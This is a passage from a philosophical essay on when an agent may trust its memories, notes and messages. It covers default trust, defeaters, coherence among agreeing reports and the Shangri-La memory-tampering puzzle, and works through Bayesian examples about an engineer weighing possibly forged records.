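Another proposal keeps the stakes as they are but requires credences to fall as the claimed stakes rise. This seems sensible for the mugger, because anyone can easily name a bigger number, so the size of the promise is a reason for suspicion. It is less convincing for a physical hazard, where nobody has chosen the number to persuade. Philosophers have not settled on any of these proposals. Each adds a restriction to the basic calculation, so whether total doubt leaves ordinary choices unchanged depends partly on which restriction the agent accepts.

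### Using the only method available

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used a related argument to defend induction, the practice of expecting observed patterns to continue. He imagined a blind man, lost in the mountains, who feels a trail with his stick. The man does not know whether the trail leads to safety or over a precipice, but he follows it because it is his only possible way out. Reichenbach argued similarly that if any method of prediction can succeed, induction can too, at least in the very long run. If a fortune teller's predictions kept coming true, someone reasoning by induction would notice and start to rely on her. If no method can succeed, it makes no difference which one people use.

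Most philosophers think the argument fails, because infinitely many other rules pass the same test. A rule that ignored the first million observations and then started counting would do just as well in the very long run, but it wouldn't help someone who has to start a pump this afternoon. The blind man's reasoning also depends on his having no alternative. If a rescue party were coming, he might do better to wait.

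Enoch and Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, develop the idea into a general account of why people may rely on their most fundamental ways of forming beliefs. They call these methods basic, and for most adults they include memory, perception and inference to the best explanation. On their account, a thinker is justified in using a method as basic, as long as there is no defeater, if some project is rationally required of the thinker and two conditions hold:

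1. The thinker can succeed in the project by using the method.
2. The thinker cannot succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

A project is rationally required if a thinker ought to pursue it given their constitution and abilities. Enoch and Schechter's examples are making sense of the world, deciding what to do, planning for the future and evaluating one's own thinking. Success means doing well enough to make the project worthwhile, so memory can meet the conditions without being perfect. Under the second condition, other methods might also work, provided none of them would work if this one failed. Memory might qualify through planning for the future, since someone with a useless memory could not carry out a plan they made the day before.

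One objection is that this kind of justification is practical and has nothing to do with truth. Someone offered a large sum to believe a claim has a practical reason to believe it but no better grounds for thinking it true. Enoch and Schechter reply that a basic method must be indispensable, not merely useful, to a project the thinker is required to pursue, not just one they happen to value. They also say that their account is meant for theorists, to explain why some basic methods are justified and others are not. The person using the method does not need to know the account, let alone use it as an argument.

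The restriction to basic methods matters for an agent with doubtful records. A person who relies on a thermometer needs a justified belief that it is accurate, and the same presumably goes for notes, messages and gauges. So the account would support the engineer's general reliance on memory but not reliance on the note about the pump.

Enoch and Schechter also accept the awkward consequence that someone whom a demon deceives about everything could have exactly the same experiences as an ordinary person and yet not be justified in using the same methods, because the methods may not be able to succeed for them. They soften this by requiring success only in some situation close enough to the thinker's own. An agent therefore can't tell from its records alone whether it meets the conditions for justification. The account is useful to a theorist because it explains what would justify trust in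 memory if things are normal, but it gives little reassurance to an agent that wonders whether they are.

### Acting on a claim and believing it

Rinard (2018), in *Pragmatic Skepticism*, goes further and describes a Pragmatic Skeptic, who thinks only practical reasons should guide belief. The Pragmatic Skeptic accepts that people have no good evidence for their ordinary beliefs, but thinks people are better off keeping those beliefs. Such a person still believes that water is safe and hemlock is poisonous, and would be foolish to ignore this when choosing a drink just because it does not count as knowledge.

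Rinard argues that this person has reason to hold the beliefs even if acting as though they were true would bring the same food and shelter. In Rinard's view, real uncertainty about whether one's family and friends exist would be deeply depressing, and people would be less motivated to help someone who might not exist. Suspending judgment would also mean resisting a strong natural inclination. These are claims about human psychology and may not hold for every agent.

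Rinard relies on ordinary beliefs when she argues that people are better off with them, which looks circular. She accepts that her argument would not persuade someone who has given those beliefs up. But she is asking whether a person who still has them should abandon them, and she thinks the sceptic has not given a practical reason to do so.

A harder case for Rinard is a teacher who gets very good evaluations one term and bad ones the next. The teacher admits that the evidence no longer shows that their teaching is excellent, but keeps believing it is, because an excellent teacher would only waste time trying to improve. Rinard concedes that, given what the teacher believes, they ought to go on believing it. She adds that other people have good reason to object, and can point out that the teacher trusts one set of evaluations and dismisses the other for no independent reason. The Pragmatic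 Skeptic's ordinary beliefs do not conflict with one another in this way. Still, the concession is a serious problem for an agent that cannot verify its records, because such an agent needs to be able to give up flattering but outdated memories, and there may be nobody around to object to them.

The general objection to these arguments is that a reason to act as if a claim is true is not a reason to believe it. The blind man has good reason to keep walking but no evidence that the trail leads to safety. Rinard would reject the demand for evidence, since she thinks only practical reasons should guide belief. The cancellation argument does not depend on either view, because it leaves the agent's credence in the sceptical scenario unchanged and shows only that this credence makes no difference to some choices.

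An agent that decides by expected value has a further reason not to let the benefits of an act influence its credences. The calculation already includes those benefits, so the agent would be counting them twice. If the chance of forgery is 0.2 on the engineer's evidence, opening the valve is worth −2 and she should leave it closed. But if her hope of gaining 10 leads her to believe that the chance is only 0.05, she will calculate that opening the valve is worth 7 and go ahead.

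## Trusting a memory or input by default

The engineer can use expected-value reasoning to decide what to do once she has a credence, but her credences depend on her memory of how the plant runs. Many philosophers who reject scepticism think she may rely on that memory without first proving it reliable. This is provisional trust, in which an agent accepts a record by default until it has a reason to doubt it. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her memory gives her prima facie justification, which is enough for justified belief as long as she has no reason to doubt the belief or its justification.

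Philosophers disagree about why this default trust is permissible. Their explanations give the same results for most everyday memories but different results when a belief has an odd history.

### Reasons for trusting first

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that we have no grounds for trusting some of our mental faculties and not others. A sceptic who doubts the senses still uses reason to make the argument. Reid replied that reason and perception came from the same maker, so anyone who thinks one is faulty should suspect the other as well. This reply works only against a sceptic who exempts reasoning from doubt, and it leaves open whether any of the faculties is accurate.

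Tyler Burge points out that "any reasoning in time must rely on memory". An engineer who adds up the flow through six pipes is no longer thinking about the first sum when she reaches the last one. On Burge's view, memory preserves the support for the earlier steps while she works on the later ones. If she had to justify her memory of each step before going on, she would need more reasoning, and she would have to remember those steps too. This is a good argument for trusting memory during a calculation, but a weaker one for trusting her memory of last spring.

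A different defence starts from what remembering is like. *Foundationalism and Memory Belief* has the example of someone who believes that their first-grade teacher was called Mrs. McDonald. They have no idea how they learned this and no other evidence for it. The philosopher John Pollock's solution is that seeming to remember something is itself a prima facie reason to believe it. Jim Pryor holds a similar view of perception, known as dogmatism. As Moretti, in *In defence of dogmatism*, explains it, an experience often gives a person prima facie justification for believing its content, and this does not rest on independent justification for believing anything else. (Despite the name, a dogmatist gives up the belief when good evidence turns up against it.)

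Michael Huemer also thinks appearances deserve trust, but he doesn't think a seeming memory is enough to justify a belief. In *The Problem of Memory Knowledge* (1999), he argues that a memory belief needs both a good reason for adopting it and a seeming memory that supports keeping it. He rejects both the view that a memory experience gives a belief a new foundation and the view that memory merely preserves the belief's original justification.

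Seeming memories also exist only while someone is recalling something, so they cannot justify the thousands of things the engineer believes about the plant but is not thinking about now. Some philosophers answer that being disposed to recall a fact also justifies believing it. Gilbert Harman and Matthew McGrath defend a simpler view, epistemic conservatism, on which believing something already gives a person some reason to keep believing it unless they have a reason to stop. McGrath calls memory beliefs that do not rest on other beliefs "innocent until proven guilty". Critics object that someone who both believes and remembers a claim would then have two supports for it, so merely remembering it would strengthen the belief. McGrath replies that two supports need not add up to a stronger one.

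Alvin Goldman's reliabilism makes a belief's justification depend on how reliably the process behind it produces true beliefs. Memory cannot improve on what goes into it, so Goldman requires only that it tends to produce true beliefs when the beliefs that enter it are true. The person does not have to know that their memory meets this standard, so they do not have to give the sceptic a proof. But the theory gives little guidance to an agent with suspect records. Whether the engineer's beliefs are justified depends on whether her memory is reliable, and she may be unable to tell.

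In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein compared some propositions to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. A historian who questions the date on a letter takes it for granted that the earth existed on that date. In *Why Coherence Is Not Enough*, van Cleve says *On Certainty* supports the view that chains of reasons can end in posits that have no justification.

In *The Perils of Dogmatism*, Crispin Wright (2007) argues that experience supports ordinary beliefs only for someone who already presumes that there is a material world and that the senses are a fairly reliable guide to it. He compares this to seeing something from a bedroom that could be a setting full moon or the headlight of a parked car. Which of these the sight is evidence for may depend on what the observer knows about the lunar cycle and the position of the room. In an earlier paper, he proposed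 that such presumptions are more than bare posits, because people are entitled to them without evidence if they have no sufficient reason to think them false and any attempt to justify them would have to rely on other presumptions that are no more secure.

Wright's proposal fits the general reliability of memory well, since nobody can investigate anything without relying on memory. But the note about the pump is not a hinge in this sense, because the engineer can doubt it and keep running the plant.

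### What counts as a reason to stop

A defeater can count against a record's content or against its source. Suppose the engineer remembers closing a valve. If she then sees water running through it, she has evidence that the memory is false. If she learns instead that a drug she took that day causes false memories, she loses her reason to think the valve is closed but gains no reason to think it is open. Philosophers call evidence against the content a rebutting defeater and evidence against the source an undercutting one. Weatherson (2015) allows for both in *Memory, Belief and Time*, where he says that a memory can be a sufficient reason for belief only if there is no evidence against the claim and no evidence that memory is unreliable.

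Learning that a note is worthless as evidence affects a credence differently from finding evidence against what the note says. The engineer's credence that someone had checked the pump was 0.7 before she saw the note and 0.978 afterwards, which is odds of about 44 to 1. If she learns that the note is worthless as evidence, she should go back to 0.7. Suppose instead that she still trusts the note but finds an unbroken seal on the pump, which anyone who checked it would almost certainly have broken. If the seal is a hundred times more likely to be unbroken when nobody has checked the pump, the odds fall to about 0.44 to 1. Her credence is then about 0.31, well below the original 0.7.

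Under provisional trust, the engineer needs to respond only when she has an actual reason to doubt a record, such as the report of forgeries, and not whenever she can imagine an error. If she then learns that the forgeries happened at another plant, that reason is defeated and the note regains most of its value. The philosopher Keith Lehrer sets a stricter standard. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes his theory, a person is justified once they can meet every objection a critic might raise, including the objection that they cannot tell whether they are hallucinating.

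An undercutting defeater is also useless to someone who does not know which beliefs it affects. Suppose the engineer once read in a manual that a relief valve opens at a certain pressure. She still believes this but has forgotten where she read it, so when she hears that the manual is full of mistakes, she cannot connect this with the valve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents such cases as a problem for the view that memory preserves justification. Either her belief stays justified although its only source has been discredited, or she loses her justification by learning something seemingly unrelated. In practice, she could avoid the problem by recording where the claim came from along with the claim itself.

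### Forgetting a reason for doubt

Suppose a colleague who often makes things up tells the engineer that the backup pump can't run on salt water. She believes him, although she knows she shouldn't. A year later she has forgotten the conversation and just seems to remember that the pump can't run on salt water. If seeming to remember something justifies believing it, her belief has become justified only because she forgot the conversation. Conservatism has the same consequence. Philosophers call this the problem of forgotten defeat.

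Many of them think the result must be wrong. Alexander Jackson sums up the objection as "garbage in, garbage out". Thomas Senor argues from symmetry that since people do not seem to lose their justification for a belief when they forget the evidence for it, they should not gain any when they forget the evidence against it.

Richard Feldman and McGrath accept the result, arguing that once the engineer has forgotten her reason for doubt, she has no reason left to give up the belief. Jennifer Lackey argues that the two kinds of forgetting need not have symmetrical effects. She also points out that someone who knows they generally form beliefs carefully has some support for a belief whose origin they have forgotten.

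Reliabilism seems to support the critics, because the belief that went into memory was unjustified. Frise distinguishes the claim that memory preserves a belief's status, whether good or bad, from the claim that memory cannot generate justification. Someone could accept the first and still think that memory sometimes justifies a belief for the first time. For example, the engineer's memory might reliably reconstruct the same fact from other things she once saw, and her belief could then count as justified under reliabilism.

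I don't expect the two sides to agree while they are assessing different things. The critics are judging how she came to hold the belief and how she has handled it since, while their opponents are judging what she should believe with the evidence she has left. When she makes a decision, she has to use that remaining evidence. If 95 of every 100 beliefs whose sources she has forgotten are true, and she has nothing else to go on, she should give each of them a credence of 0.95, including the one about salt water. A bystander who remembers the conversation should give that one a much lower credence. She can't recover what she has forgotten about the source by thinking harder, but she could have preserved it by writing "heard from an unreliable colleague" at the time.

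### A duplicate without a past

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection specific to conservatism. Ric has a normal life and many justified beliefs stored in memory. An evil demon then creates Vic, who is mentally identical to Ric. Vic's stored beliefs are plausibly as justified as Ric's, since everything looks the same to both of them. But Vic has not believed anything before, so under conservatism he has no reason to keep his beliefs at the moment of his creation. A moment later, because he has now held them briefly, they have some justification under conservatism, although nothing in his mind has changed.

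A conservative can reply that the theory is about whether to keep a belief, and nobody can keep a belief in the first instant of having it. This reply makes the jump less arbitrary, but it leaves Vic's beliefs unsupported at that first instant. Pollock's view can immediately support whatever Vic seems to remember. A reliabilist can deny that Vic is as well placed as Ric, because a demon, not a reliable process, produced Vic's beliefs. The theories give the following verdicts when the person has no current reason for doubt.

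| | Bad origin, since forgotten | Vic at his creation | Unreliable memory that seems normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming to remember is enough | justified | justified in what he recalls | justified |
| Conservatism | justified | not yet | justified |
| Reliabilism | usually not justified | probably not justified | not justified |

Under reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends partly on facts about the past and about how reliable memory is, which an agent with only its present records cannot look up. (Whether justification can depend on anything outside the present moment is a separate dispute.) Vic could follow the other two views, but they count some badly flawed beliefs as justified.

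### Certifying a source by its own output

Suppose an engineer trusts a pressure gauge by default. When it reads 40, she believes that the pressure is 40. She can also see that the gauge reads 40, so she concludes that it is right this time. After a hundred readings, she has counted a hundred successes and no failures, and she infers that the gauge is very accurate, though she has never compared it with anything else. If default trust justifies each step, it seems to justify this conclusion too. Philosophers call this the problem of easy knowledge.

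McBride (2017), in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, considers a shorter version, in which a person looks at a table that appears red and reasons as follows:

1. The table is red.
2. If the table is red, it is not white with red lights shining on it.
3. So the table is not white with red lights shining on it.

A white table under red lights would have looked the same as a red table, so looking at the table seems a poor way to rule out that it is white and lit by red lights. McBride notes that the person apparently needed warrant for ruling this out before they looked.

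One reply is that a procedure tests a gauge only if it could show that the gauge is wrong. The engineer's procedure would have counted the gauge as right whatever it read, so she learns nothing about its accuracy by repeating the procedure a hundred times. She can still use the gauge to learn the pressure. A weaker reply is that a person can be justified in believing the premises without being justified in believing what obviously follows from them. But it would be strange to be confident that the table is red and less confident that it isn't a white table under red lights.

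Wright makes a related diagnosis of a famous argument by G. E. Moore, who held up his hands and concluded that there is an external world. Wright argues that Moore's experience supports the claim that he has hands only if he already presumes that there is an external world, so it cannot also support that presumption. This blocks Moore's inference but gives up part of what dogmatists wanted, because experience can no longer support a belief about his hands without the prior presumption.

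### White's Bayesian objection

In *Problems for Dogmatism*, Roger White (2006) uses probability to argue that an appearance justifies a belief only if the person has independent justification for rejecting the possibility that the appearance is deceptive. Dogmatists hold that having no reason to suspect deception is enough.

Write L for "the table looks red" and T for "the table is white with red lights shining on it". If T is true, the table is certain to look red, so P(L given T) = 1. Bayes' rule then gives

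P(T given L) = P(T) / P(L).

P(L) cannot be greater than 1, so seeing a table that looks red never lowers the probability of the trick, and raises it unless the table was certain to look red anyway. Suppose that red tables always look red, and that tables of other colours look red only under the trick lighting. Some illustrative starting credences then give the following result.

| Possibility | Before looking | After the table looks red |
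|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.10 | 0.909 |
| White under red lights | 0.01 | 0.091 |
| Anything else | 0.89 | 0 |

The person ends up confident that the table is red, but looking has lowered their credence that there is no trick from 99% to about 91%. The trick involves a white table, so a red table would rule it out. Their credence that the table is red therefore cannot end up higher than their original credence that there was no trick. Someone who began with a 50% credence in the trick could not become more than 50% confident that the table is red by looking.

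Moretti replies that White has used the wrong evidence. White's calculation starts from the person's belief that the table looks red, whereas a dogmatist thinks the experience itself justifies believing that the table is red, and the two need not support that belief equally. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, question the rules of probability instead. In ordinary probability theory, credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Under a non-classical alternative they can add up to less, which leaves room for an experience to raise both. This probably doesn't solve the problem, because a modified form of the objection may survive the change of logic.

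Moretti's distinction helps less with notes and instruments than with perception. The engineer's evidence about the pump is that a note is present, which would also be true if someone had forged it. So if she uses Bayes' rule, trusting the note requires a low credence in forgery before she reads it. Wright's entitlement could explain why she may start with a low credence in wholesale deception, but it doesn't establish how common forgery is at the plant.

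### Whether agreement can replace a check

An agent that cannot check a record may still have other records that agree with it. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made such agreement part of his theory of memory in 1946. In van Cleve's account of the theory, anything a person remembers has some credibility just because they remember it, and this credibility can rise much higher when memories support one another.

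Lewis compared memories to witnesses who are not very reliable but who independently tell the same story. A false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories, so several witnesses would be very unlikely to tell the same one unless it were true. He insisted that the witnesses be independent, because otherwise their agreement would count as evidence even if they had met and changed their stories to match.

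The arithmetic is simple when the reports make the same claim. Suppose the engineer's credence in the claim is 0.5, so the odds are even, and each report is four times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. With independent reports, each one multiplies the odds by four:

odds after n reports = 1 × 4^n.

Three reports make the odds 64 to 1, which is a credence of 64/65, or about 0.985. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the credence at 0.8. If the reports are independent but equally likely whether the claim is true or false, none of them changes the odds.

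| Agreeing reports | Independent and informative | Copies of one informative report | Unrelated to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The last column settles a dispute between Lewis and Laurence BonJour, at least on the usual definitions. BonJour claimed that independent witnesses could establish a story by agreeing even if none had any credibility alone. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proves that they cannot. He counts two reports as independent if, given whether the reported facts are true, neither report changes the probability of the other. If neither report alone changes the probability of its own content, the two together don't change it either.

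BonJour was right that the witnesses may each be more likely to be wrong than right. Van Cleve discusses a formula of Huemer's for two witnesses who choose among n equally likely answers. Each of them is right with probability p, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

(n − 1)p² / [(n − 1)p² + (1 − p)²].

Suppose two people each report the last digit of a number plate, and each is right only 30% of the time. If they name the same digit, it is correct with probability 0.62. With a hundred possible answers instead of ten, the probability rises to about 0.95. (Van Cleve gives 0.86, but the formula does not produce that number.) Agreement makes an answer more likely to be correct as long as each person does better than random guessing.

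Huemer (2006), reviewing Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, finds one way around the proof. Two reports that are worthless separately can still be informative together if they are more likely to occur together when the claim is true. Suppose two lamps are each lit half the time, whether or not a door is locked. When the door is locked, the lamps are either both lit or both dark, and when it is unlocked, only one is lit. An engineer learns nothing from seeing one lit lamp, but if she sees that both are lit, she can infer that the door is locked. She has to know how the lamps are wired to make this inference, though, and Huemer doubts that agreement alone could justify an assumption of this kind.

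Olsson's criticism also affects Lewis's own position. Lewis says that memories have some initial credibility but that nobody can assign it a number, and he thinks this doesn't matter if enough memories agree. Olsson objects that the final probability depends on the number. Ten agreeing reports are practically conclusive if each is four times as likely when its claim is true as when it is false, but if each is only 1.05 times as likely, they raise the engineer's probability from 0.5 to just 0.62. Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, find that the strong link Lewis needs between agreement and probability depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them.

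Independence is an even bigger problem for memory. As Huemer notes, someone who seems to remember one thing is more likely to seem to remember other things that fit with it. Other people's accounts also change what we remember. In the misinformation effect, which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus studied, a witness hears a misleading account of an event and later incorporates it into their own memory. If the engineer and a colleague discussed an accident before writing their reports, the reports may agree partly because of that conversation.

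A moderate doubt about independence removes much of the benefit of agreement. Suppose each report has a probability of 0.8 of appearing if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, and the engineer thinks there is an even chance that the second and third reports were copied from the first. The probability of three agreeing reports is then 0.656 if the claim is true and 0.104 if it is false. If she initially thought the claim was as likely to be true as false, her credence should now be about 0.86, compared with 0.985 if she knew the reports were independent. A fourth and fifth report with the same doubtful origin would still leave her credence below 0.87.

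In Lewis's defence, Huemer argues that even if Lewis has not proved that memory is reliable enough, he has explained how memory beliefs could be justified, and that may be sufficient if the burden of proof is on the sceptic. But van Cleve thinks memory needs more initial credibility than Lewis gives it. Someone who remembers seeing a skunk, remembers smelling one and now finds the rubbish bin knocked over has three pieces of evidence that fit together. They fit because skunks smell and raid bins, which people know from remembered experience. Van Cleve follows Russell in concluding that some memories must be able to give knowledge even without other evidence that agrees with them.

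So agreement between records can verify them when they have separate sources and each source is at least somewhat informative. Verification means comparing a record with a source whose errors do not depend on the record's own. An agent that counts matching entries without checking where they came from may have counted one report several times.

### How far default trust extends

Default trust lets the engineer start from what she remembers and perceives without first proving that memory and perception are generally reliable. She can reason from a remembered fact until she finds a reason to doubt it. But a justified belief may still be too uncertain to act on. With the values used earlier, she needs a credence of about 0.91 before starting the pump, and having no reason for doubt does not by itself justify a credence that high.

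The case for trust is also stronger for memories than for notes and messages. Weatherson knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, although he did not see it and cannot remember learning it. On his view, the fact that they won became part of his evidence in 2005 and still is, so he does not have to infer it from what he now seems to remember. He thinks testimony is different, because when someone says that the White Sox won, the hearer's immediate evidence is that the person said so. Some philosophers think this is enough reason to believe the speaker if there is no reason for doubt, but Elizabeth Fricker accuses them of recommending gullibility.

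Some philosophers treat memory as testimony from one's past self, so that remembering is like reading one's own diary. One objection is that this view gives equal weight to all of a person's past judgments, even though they had much better reasons for some than for others. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued, conversely, that a notebook can be part of a person's memory. On either view, a notebook that only its owner can write in deserves default trust more than a public noticeboard does. An AI agent that keeps its memory in a text file is literally reading a diary, and whether it should trust the file by default depends on who else can edit it.

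The case for trusting a memory also weakens with age. Huemer holds that justification declines over time because each day brings new possibilities of error. Even if time alone changes nothing when a memory is intact, the engineer usually can't tell whether it is, and the facts may have changed since it was formed.

Default trust is weakest when someone else could have written the record, the agent cannot trace its origin, and it contains a request for an action that might benefit the writer. The message telling the engineer to open a valve at once meets all three conditions. Forgers make this request far more often than genuine senders do, so she has a reason not to trust the message by default as soon as she reads it.

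## What to believe when memory may have been altered

An agent that trusts its memory by default has a reason to stop when it learns that someone may have tampered with that memory. Philosophers have mostly used a story that Frank Arntzenius published in 2003 to discuss how far the agent's credence should then fall.

### Two roads to Shangri-La

The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide which road each traveller takes to the city. If it lands heads, he goes through the mountains and keeps his memories of the journey. If it lands tails, he goes by sea, and as he enters the city the guardians replace his memory of the voyage with a false memory of the mountains. The traveller knows about this arrangement from the start, so once he is inside the city he no longer knows which road he took.

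Weatherson calls the traveller Hugh and considers the case where the coin lands heads. Before the toss, Hugh's credence that he will go through the mountains is 1/2. Once he is in the mountains, it is 1 or very close to it. He then enters the city with his memory unaltered. Arntzenius says that Hugh's credence should still fall back to 1/2, because Hugh knows that he would seem to remember the mountains whichever way he had come. The only useful thing he knows is that the coin was fair.

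Hugh's memory is accurate, but it is no evidence of what happened, because he would have it whether or not the event had happened. Similarly, a note saying the pump was checked is no evidence of a check if the note would be there either way.

### How much a possible alteration matters

Suppose the guardians replace the memories of only some sea travellers, each with probability q, and leave the others with their memories of the sea. Write M for "Hugh came through the mountains" and m for "Hugh seems to remember the mountains". Bayes' rule gives

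P(M given m) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × q) = 1/(1 + q).

| Chance that a sea traveller gets a false memory (q) | Credence in the mountains | Credence in the sea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

When q is small, Hugh's credence in the sea is almost equal to q, so if tampering were a tenth as common, his doubt would be about a tenth as large. He needs to estimate how often alteration happens, because knowing only that it is possible doesn't tell him how much to doubt his memory.

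The starting credence matters too. In general, the odds that a memory is genuine are the odds before consulting it, divided by q. If the coin lands heads only one time in ten, Hugh's credence in the mountains should be 0.1 when the guardians alter every sea traveller's memory (q = 1), about 0.53 when q = 0.1, and about 0.92 when q = 0.01.

The engineer can use the same formula. Suppose she remembers checking the pump, and without that memory she would think it equally likely that she had or hadn't. With the values used earlier, she needs to be about 91% confident that she checked the pump before starting it, which is the confidence the formula gives at q = 0.1. So she should start it if the chance that she would falsely remember the check, had she never made it, is below one in ten. If that chance is one in a hundred, starting the pump has an expected value of about 8.9.

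### Losing a certainty without learning anything

Arntzenius presented the story as a problem for conditionalization, the rule for updating credences on new evidence. If Hugh is certain of M on the mountain road, then P(M given E) is 1 for any evidence E he thinks possible, so conditionalizing can never lower his credence in M to 1/2.

Hedden points out in *Time-Slice Rationality* that the difficulty remains even if Hugh is not absolutely certain. If his credence were 0.99 while he was on the road, conditionalization would leave it at 0.99 on arrival, because he would have exactly the experiences he expected to have on either route.

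Ordinary forgetting causes a similar problem. In an example from William Talbott, someone eating spaghetti for dinner is certain of it at the time. Later they forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. Their credence that they ate it that night should then be 0.1, although they have learned nothing that counts against it. Hugh's case is stranger because he has not forgotten anything.

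Rescorla (2016), in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, denies that either person breaks the rule. In his formulation, the rule applies only when a new certainty causes the agent's credences to change. Forgetting and Hugh's loss of certainty on arrival are different causes, so conditionalization does not apply to either. Rescorla finds it intriguing that the mere threat of memory loss can make it rational to give up a certainty.

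Hedden replies that a rule that doesn't cover the Shangri-La case cannot be a complete account of rational belief change. Rescorla agrees that agents need further rules for such cases.

### Deferring to a future self

The story also conflicts with the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It tells an agent to treat its future self as an expert. If P0 is its credence now and P1 its credence later, then for any claim A,

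P0(A given that P1(A) = r) = r.

So an agent's present credence should equal the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Hedden gives an example that makes this attractive. A patient has an unopened letter with the results of a blood test. If the patient learns that they will be optimistic about their health after reading it, they should be optimistic already.

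On the mountain road, however, Hugh knows that his credence in M will soon be 1/2. Under the reflection principle, he should lower it to 1/2 now, while he is looking at the mountains. The principle fails just as badly in David Christensen's example of someone who is about to take a drug that will make them 99% sure that they can fly.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, restricts the principle to agents who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. With some idealizing assumptions, this restricted version follows from the laws of probability. Few agents are that sure of themselves, so Briggs also derives a version with a correction:

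P0(A given that P1(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which the agent expects the future credence r to exceed what its evidence will support, judged from its present point of view. On the mountain road, Hugh expects a future credence of 0.5 in something that he can now see is true. D is therefore 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. He should go on believing what he sees.

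The correction also helps with persuasive messages. In a case that Briggs takes from Patrick Maher, a magician will announce how a coin landed, so eloquently that his listener will be completely convinced. The listener is 90% sure that the magician knows the result and assumes that otherwise he will guess. If he announces heads, the chance that the coin landed heads is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but the listener's credence will have risen to 1, so D is 0.05. The listener can therefore work out before the conversation how much to discount the certainty they will feel afterwards.

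### Whether past evidence still counts

Hugh saw the mountains. Philosophers disagree about whether having seen them can still support his belief once he is in the city, or whether only his present state of mind matters.

Hedden takes the second view and calls it time-slice rationality. On this view, what someone should believe at a given time does not depend directly on their attitudes at other times, though earlier attitudes can matter through the traces they leave. People should also treat their own past and future opinions just as they treat other people's. Part of Hedden's argument is that being rational means believing what is sensible from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. In the city, Hugh's perspective includes a memory of the mountains that he would have had anyway. Sarah Moss agrees about Hugh, saying that he can no longer trust his apparent memory.

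Hedden's other argument uses a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But we can work out what the Los Angeles copy should believe about physics from her present evidence, without settling that question. Conditionalization relates a person's new credences to their old ones, so it makes the answer depend on whether she is the same person as the original.

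Hedden says that this view doesn't excuse a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day for no reason, because the physicist's evidence stays the same all day and the same evidence requires the same beliefs. This argument depends on the controversial assumption that a body of evidence never permits more than one rational opinion.

Weatherson and David James Barnett think that past evidence can still count. Weatherson holds that a remembered fact stays in a person's evidence until they have a reason for doubt. In support, Weatherson describes a man who uses a remembered theorem to prove a new result. If the man's evidence were only that he seems to remember the theorem, his proof would rest partly on a fact about his own psychology and would no longer count as pure mathematical reasoning.

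Barnett argues that if seeming to remember something were enough to justify believing it, too many beliefs would be justified. Suppose someone forms one belief for good reasons on Monday and another for bad reasons on Tuesday, then recalls both on Wednesday without thinking about the reasons. If recalling a belief were enough to justify it, the second belief would have become rational overnight. Weatherson is less convinced by this argument because the person in Barnett's example has forgotten nothing, so the poor evidence for the second belief is still available to count against it.

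Weatherson agrees that Hugh cannot rely on his memory. To explain why, he imagines that Hugh wears a hidden camera and that a friend, Laurie, watches the journey on a distant screen. That night they both seem to remember that Hugh went through the mountains. Laurie can trust her memory because the guardians had no access to it, but Hugh has reason to doubt his, because a different coin toss would have left him with a false memory. Weatherson admits that part of this still puzzles him, since if memory only preserves evidence, it is not obvious why doubts about memory should take the evidence away.

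### Sati and Joe

Weatherson complicates the story to separate the two views. At the foot of the road, an attendant offers a traveller called Sati a choice of two yeast spreads, Vegemite and Marmite. She has always preferred Vegemite, so she chooses it and goes up through the mountains. On the way she sees a worried man waiting for a priest to toss a coin.

In the city she learns the reason. The priests dislike people who choose Marmite, so they toss a coin for each one. Those who get tails go by the sea, and the priests then wipe their memories of the trip and give them false memories of always having preferred Vegemite, choosing it, and watching someone else face the coin. Joe, who prefers Marmite, gets tails. By the time he arrives, he seems to remember exactly what Sati remembers.

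If evidence consists only of present impressions, Sati and Joe have the same evidence and should believe the same things. Weatherson finds this implausible. He thinks Sati knows that she chose Vegemite, whereas Joe should not be very confident that he did. Sati would have been in danger only if she had had both a different upbringing and an unlucky coin toss. She knows that she would have had a reason to distrust her memory in other circumstances, but Weatherson does not think this gives her a reason to distrust it now.

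He also denies that Sati may trust her memory because tampering was improbable. In his view, she first has the evidence that she likes Vegemite, and that evidence makes it improbable that anyone altered her memory.

The difficulty is that Joe would say the same. Suppose that a fraction f of all travellers choose Marmite. Of the people in the city who seem to remember choosing Vegemite, the share whose memory is genuine is

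(1 − f) / (1 − f/2).

This is about 0.995 if one traveller in a hundred chooses Marmite, 0.947 if one in ten does, and 0.667 if half do. If only present evidence counts, Sati and Joe should have the same credence. That credence would be high when Marmite is unpopular, so Joe would be rational but unlucky.

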